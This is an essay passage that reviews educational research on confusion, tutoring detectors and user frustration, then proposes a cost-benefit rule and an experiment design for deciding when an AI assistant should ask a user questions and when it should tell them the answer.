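In *Confusion can be beneficial for learning*, D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues (2014) deliberately confused students. Each student discussed the quality of several research studies with two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student. The characters gave their opinions of a study and then asked the real student to decide. Sometimes both characters were right, sometimes they contradicted each other, and sometimes both were wrong.

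Mempowered's *Desirable difficulty for effective learning*, a blog post about the research, says the first experiment had 64 students and the second had 76. Students in the first were not very confused overall, so in the second the characters agreed at first and disagreed later. Some students then got a text to help them work out who was right.

Students who were confused by the contradictions learned substantially more than when the characters agreed, and could even find flaws in studies very different from the ones they had discussed. Students who were not confused learned about the same amount either way. Few students admitted to being confused, so the researchers judged confusion more by how students answered questions just after a contradiction.

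*Impact of Agent Role on Confusion Induction and Learning* (Lehman and Graesser, 2014) repeated the experiment with 32 undergraduates and replaced the tutor with a second student character. In one discussion, the characters disagreed about a diet pill trial. The trial was flawed because its comparison group took nothing instead of a placebo. The table shows how often students later found the flaw in a new study similar to one they had discussed.

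| Opinions the students heard | Students who reported little confusion | Students who reported more confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both characters right | 57% | 27% |
| Only the female character right | 53% | 65% |
| Only the male character right | 47% | 60% |
| Both characters wrong | 50% | 22% |

Among the more confused students, the success rate was 60 or 65 per cent for those who heard a disagreement and 27 per cent for those who did not. But students who heard two correct opinions and were not confused did almost as well (57 per cent). The large difference depends on the 27 per cent, which the reported percentages imply was 3 cases out of 11. Those students were confused without hearing a disagreement, so they may have been the ones who found the subject hardest.

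The other results are also weak. The overall statistical test of whether the effect of contradictions depended on confusion had a $p$-value of 0.067. Lehman and Graesser found no reliable difference between the conditions when they counted all the students together, or on a harder test.

In all these experiments, the researchers randomly assigned contradictions but could not randomly assign confusion. The results show that some students learn more after a contradiction and that it tends to confuse these students, but not that making the other students more confused would have helped them.

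An assistant can create a useful mismatch without arguing. Sullins, Console and colleagues (2019), in *Not all confusion is productive*, randomly assigned people to a lecture or to one of three ways of causing confusion. "Breakdown scenarios", in which something has failed and the learner has to work out why, helped more than questions meant to provoke deep thought. An assistant could ask someone who put £10,000 into the fund, "If the fund falls 20 per cent and then rises 20 per cent, you'll have £9,600. Where did the other £400 go?" This shows them that their rule fails and gives them figures to work with.

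### Who gains from being confused

Lehman, D'Mello and Graesser used a harsher method in *Who Benefits from Confusion Induction during Learning?* (2013). Their computer tutor sometimes told students that a correct answer was wrong or a wrong answer was correct, and corrected this false feedback by the end of the conversation. They grouped 156 students by ability and by what they called cognitive drive, which included interest, effort and a liking for difficult material.

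After being told that a correct answer was wrong, able and driven students found the flaw in a similar study 54 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for students low in both ability and drive. The groups did not differ reliably after accurate feedback. The able and driven students had an advantage only if they spent longer reading the explanation that followed, which suggests that confusion helps people who have the ability and patience to resolve it.

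D'Mello and Graesser therefore don't recommend deliberately confusing students who are struggling, unmotivated or likely to drop out. VanLehn and colleagues did find that dialogue helped novices most when the material was above their level, but those novices had a tutor to help them through each difficulty, while the students here mostly had to rely on a text.

An assistant shouldn't copy this method anyway. Telling users they are wrong when they are right is dishonest, and a user who closes the window early would miss the correction.

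Lehman (2014), in *Interventions to Regulate Confusion during Learning*, found that expert tutors most often responded to a confused student by explaining something directly. Students also said in a survey that they wanted more information and feedback when confused. In Lehman's experiments, however, students learned when the help gave them a chance to think about the idea. A short explanation followed by one problem could give students both the information they want and a chance to think.

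Students' confidence matters too. Lehman describes a spoken physics tutor, UNC-ITSpoke, that responded to how uncertain students sounded as well as whether they were right. Its designers considered confident wrong answers the most serious case, because the students don't know they are wrong. Students learned more with this tutor than with the ordinary version, but only if they were often uncertain and so got more of the extra help.

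The fund owner is wrong but certain, and that certainty may make telling more effective. *Memory and truth*, by Metcalfe and Eich, reports five experiments in which people remembered a correction better when they had been confident in their mistake. The questions tested general knowledge, so the result shows that people remember a surprising fact, not that they understand the reason for it. Still, "A 20 per cent rise won't get you back to where you started" may be surprising enough to get the owner's attention without a question.

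### Detectors built for tutors

Researchers have built programs that try to detect from a student's behaviour when help isn't working. They train most of these detectors on examples that people have labelled.

Ryan Baker, Albert Corbett and Kenneth Koedinger built an early detector of help abuse in 2004. Observers in classrooms noted which students were abusing help from a Cognitive Tutor. The researchers trained a program to recognise these students from data in the software's logs, such as how quickly they acted and how many errors they made. It identified about 88 per cent of the students who abused help and learned little, and wrongly flagged about 15 per cent of those who never abused it. It couldn't reliably identify students who abused help but learned well anyway. Some of these students may have been studying the last hint as a worked example, as Shih and colleagues suggested.

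Even a fairly accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 students abuse help and learn little, and the rest never abuse it. A detector with these error rates would correctly flag 88 students and wrongly flag 135. Offering every flagged student an extra exercise would do little harm, but accusing them all of cheating would do a lot. Baker's group also found that a detector trained on one lesson worked less well on others, although training it on several lessons helped.

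In 2013, Joseph Beck and Yue Gong described another problem, "wheel-spinning", meaning practice without progress. They counted a student as wheel-spinning after ten problems on a skill without three correct answers in a row, which a tutoring system can detect from its logs alone. They found that students who did not master a skill fairly quickly would probably never master it in the same software. The ten-problem cut-off is arbitrary, though, and a slow student might have succeeded on the eleventh.

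An assistant could use a much shorter version of this rule. If the fund owner still says 20 per cent after two explanations, the assistant could stop explaining and start asking questions.

Emotions are harder to label. In one study, 28 students spent about half an hour with AutoTutor, then watched recordings of themselves and labelled their emotions at about 100 points. Other students and two trained judges labelled the same recordings. Confused students tended to lower their brows, sit upright and give slow, short answers, often after a vague hint or negative feedback. But among 1,167 replies, researchers found only one explicit statement of emotion, "I'm confused".

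D'Mello and Graesser also describe a program that detected confusion in 27 students from their heart activity, skin response and the activity of the muscle that lowers the brow. It distinguished confusion from other states only moderately well, even with sensors that a chatbot doesn't have.

Emotion detectors often fail on groups they weren't trained on. In 2014 Jaclyn Ocumpaugh and colleagues trained detectors on urban, suburban or rural students who used the same mathematics software in the north-eastern United States. A detector trained mainly on one group did not work well on the others, but training on all three gave better results. An assistant has users of every age in many countries, so its developers would need to test a detector separately on different groups.

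Knowing how a student feels doesn't always help a tutor teach better. One version of AutoTutor detected students' emotions and replied to confusion with encouragement such as "Just keep going and I'm sure you'll get it." Nye and colleagues report that this helped students who knew little about the subject, but Lehman says that other students did not learn more from it.

### Detecting frustration in chatbot conversations

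A chatbot can usually judge a user's mood only from their words. Mireia Hernandez Caralt and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model detected frustrated users of a commercial chatbot better than keyword lists or standard programs for judging the tone of a text. But detecting frustration doesn't identify its cause. A user may be annoyed because the assistant asked too many questions, because it disputed a correct claim, or because they just learned they were wrong.

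It may be easier to detect what people do with an answer. *RelianceScope* (Jin, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 79 students in a web programming course used a chatbot. It classified how much thought students put into each request for help and how they used the reply. "Give me code" was a passive request, and pasting in the result was a passive use.

Jin and colleagues tested whether language models could assign the same labels. They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct ($P$) with the share of real cases that the model finds ($R$):

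$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

On a scale where a perfect detector scores 1, the models scored 0.81 for passive requests, 0.76 for passive use of replies, and lower on the other labels, all in one course. Detecting how students used a reply also required a record of their changes to the code, and a general assistant often has no such record. If the fund owner reads "25 per cent" and leaves, the assistant can't tell whether they understood it, copied it or ignored it.

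Better detection of users' confusion would be useful. In *GuideAI*, Shukla, Modi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 66 people, mostly about learning with AI, and 42 per cent said they had abandoned its help when it did not adjust to their confusion. One complained that AI systems "can't tell when an explanation isn't landing". Shukla and colleagues built a tutor that tracks the user's eyes, heart rate and posture. In a test with 25 people, it improved scores and reduced frustration compared with AI tutors that did not adapt. But it also offered breathing exercises and corrected people's posture, so the test doesn't show how much detecting confusion contributed. The method is also impractical for everyday questions, since few people would put on a wristband to ask one.

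Dissatisfaction is also a poor guide to whether a reply was right. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each rated 18 exchanges with an AI. They were most satisfied with true answers but preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones. Explaining a refusal made people more satisfied when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent.

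A question, like a refusal, leaves the user without an answer. Users might therefore accept an occasional question if the assistant explains why it is asking, but get annoyed if it asks one in every conversation.

An assistant should use signs of annoyance to decide how to continue, not to judge whether its correction was right. If the fund owner replies "just tell me", the assistant should stop asking questions and say 25 per cent, rather than decide that 20 per cent was right.

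### A rule for asking or telling

Suppose the assistant is confident that the user is wrong and only has to decide how to correct them. It should ask when

$$r(V + L) - c_1 > aV - c_2$$

- $r$ is the chance that questions lead the user to the correction.
- $a$ is the chance that the user accepts a correction the assistant states.
- $V$ is the value of having the correction now.
- $L$ is the extra lasting gain from working it out, beyond what the user would have learned from being told.
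- $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of asking and of telling, in time and irritation.

For example, take the invented values $r$ = 0.64, $a$ = 0.9, $V$ = 10, $c_1$ = 3 and $c_2$ = 1. (This $r$ happens to match the share of errors that participants corrected with Asher and colleagues' Socratic tutor.) Telling is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. If $L$ is 6, asking is worth 0.64 × 16 − 3 = 7.24, so the assistant should tell. If $L$ is 10, asking is worth 0.64 × 20 − 3 = 9.8, so it should ask.

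The two are equal when

$$L = \frac{aV - c_2 + c_1}{r} - V$$

which is about 7.2 with these numbers. The next table changes one thing at a time.

| Situation | How large $L$ must be for asking to win |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 7.2 |
| Questions succeed only 30 per cent of the time | 26.7 |
| The correction is worth three times as much now ($V$ = 30) | 15.3 |
| Asking costs twice as much ($c_1$ = 6) | 11.9 |
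| The assistant tells the user if questions fail, and everyone stays to hear it | 2.7 |
| The same, but half of those who haven't found the answer leave first | 4.9 |

Questions are less likely than a statement to get a correction across, and that matters more when the mistake would have serious consequences. This is the reason for the third row, even though an important mistake might seem to deserve more discussion. For example, a fund owner who is about to move money should get the figure first.

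The last two rows show how much it helps to give the answer when questions fail. They assume that people who stay accept the correction as often as people told at once, and that telling them has the same downside as usual. Asking is then much less risky, but only if most people stay for the answer. The middle-school students who ignored Khanmigo after most of their mistakes suggest that many users wouldn't.

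The rule also explains why one policy won't suit everyone. Someone studying for an exam on percentages may gain a lot from working out the answer, and an occasional failure does them little harm. The café owner will make similar estimates for years, so $L$ may be large for them too. For the medical facts the statin user needs, $r$ is close to zero.

In practice, $L$ is the hardest number to estimate. Asher and colleagues' results suggest that it is modest for many adults, but nobody has measured it for people who come to an assistant with a decision to make.

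### Testing asking against telling

A developer could estimate these numbers by having the assistant choose at random between asking and telling when the two sides are close, because neither choice is then likely to be much worse for the user. When the rule gives a clear answer, the assistant should follow it. The developer should tell users about the test and exclude urgent decisions from it.

The assistant should assign each person to one method for the whole test, rather than choosing a method for every message. Someone who has to work out an answer on Monday may think differently about a problem on Tuesday, so if the method changed in between, it would be hard to tell which one had the effect. Irritation also builds up over several conversations, so a test of single messages would miss some of it.

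Both groups need the same information and the same chance to try again after a mistake, which the groups in Asher and colleagues' study didn't have. A third group that gets an explanation and then one new problem would show whether the questions help or people just need another try.

The share of people who reach the correction in each group gives $r$ and $a$. The time they spend, how often they leave and how often they ask the assistant to stop roughly indicate $c_1$ and $c_2$. A developer can't measure irritation exactly, and still has to decide how many points to deduct for an annoyed user.

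To estimate $L$, the developer needs an unaided test. A week later, the assistant might invite people to solve the problem about a 40 per cent fall. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations at the usual 5 per cent threshold, each group needs roughly

$$n = \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people who take the test. That is 400 per group for an effect of 0.2 SD and 1,600 for an effect of 0.1. If only a quarter of users reply, the developer has to start with 1,600 or 6,400 in each group. Most of the experiments in this field were far smaller, but a popular assistant could find that many users in a day.

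Missing replies could still bias the result. If questions annoy the people who learn least from them, those people may ignore the later test, and questioning will look better than it was. The developer should compare how many people reply in each group, and include everyone who left early when measuring what share accepted the correction.

Developers should record satisfaction separately from test scores, once right after the conversation and again with the later test. If questions raise later scores and people like them, there is a good case for asking more often. If they raise later scores but people dislike them, the developer can try fewer or easier questions before giving up on the method. If people enjoy the questions but don't learn more, the assistant can offer them as an option but shouldn't describe them as better teaching.

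A later test on claims like the café owner's would have no single right answer, so the developer could instead ask people to find the weakest assumption in a new plan. Graders would mark the replies without knowing which method each person had. The results would be less certain, because even teachers disagree about arguments, as Favero and colleagues' markers did.

### Learning when to ask from random choices

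Min Chi, Kurt VanLehn and colleagues used random choices to train Cordillera, a computer tutor for college physics. At many points in a conversation, Cordillera could either ask the student for the next step or give it. It could also either ask for a justification or move on.

The researchers first had Cordillera make these decisions at random with 64 students, who took tests before and after. They then used reinforcement learning to estimate which choice led to larger learning gains in each situation. A situation might include how well the student had been doing and how much the tutor had recently told them. This produced a policy, which is a set of rules for when to elicit and when to tell.

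The first trained policies did not clearly improve on random choices. In a later experiment that kept the physics content the same, students learned more with a policy designed to increase learning than with one designed to reduce it.

This is some of the best evidence that the timing of questions matters. It also fits Chi, Jordan and VanLehn's suggestion that tutors had been choosing their questions badly. A tutor that asks a question at every step may help at some points, waste time at others and teach no better overall than a good text.

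But the experiment compared the trained policy with a deliberately bad one, so it doesn't show that the trained policy would have taught more than always telling, or more than asking only after an explanation had failed. Each group also had only about 30 students, and all of them were studying physics with software that had the right answers.

An assistant's developers could apply the same method to the random choices in their own test. They would do better to start with a few facts about each conversation than with a detector of the user's feelings. These facts could include whether the user asked for an explanation, whether an earlier explanation failed, whether a decision is urgent and whether the user knows enough to answer a question. Developers could easily check a policy based on these facts and see why the assistant asked a question. They should then test the policy on new users against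 two simple alternatives. In one, the assistant always tells the user the answer. In the other, it tells the user the answer first and asks a question only if the user is still stuck.
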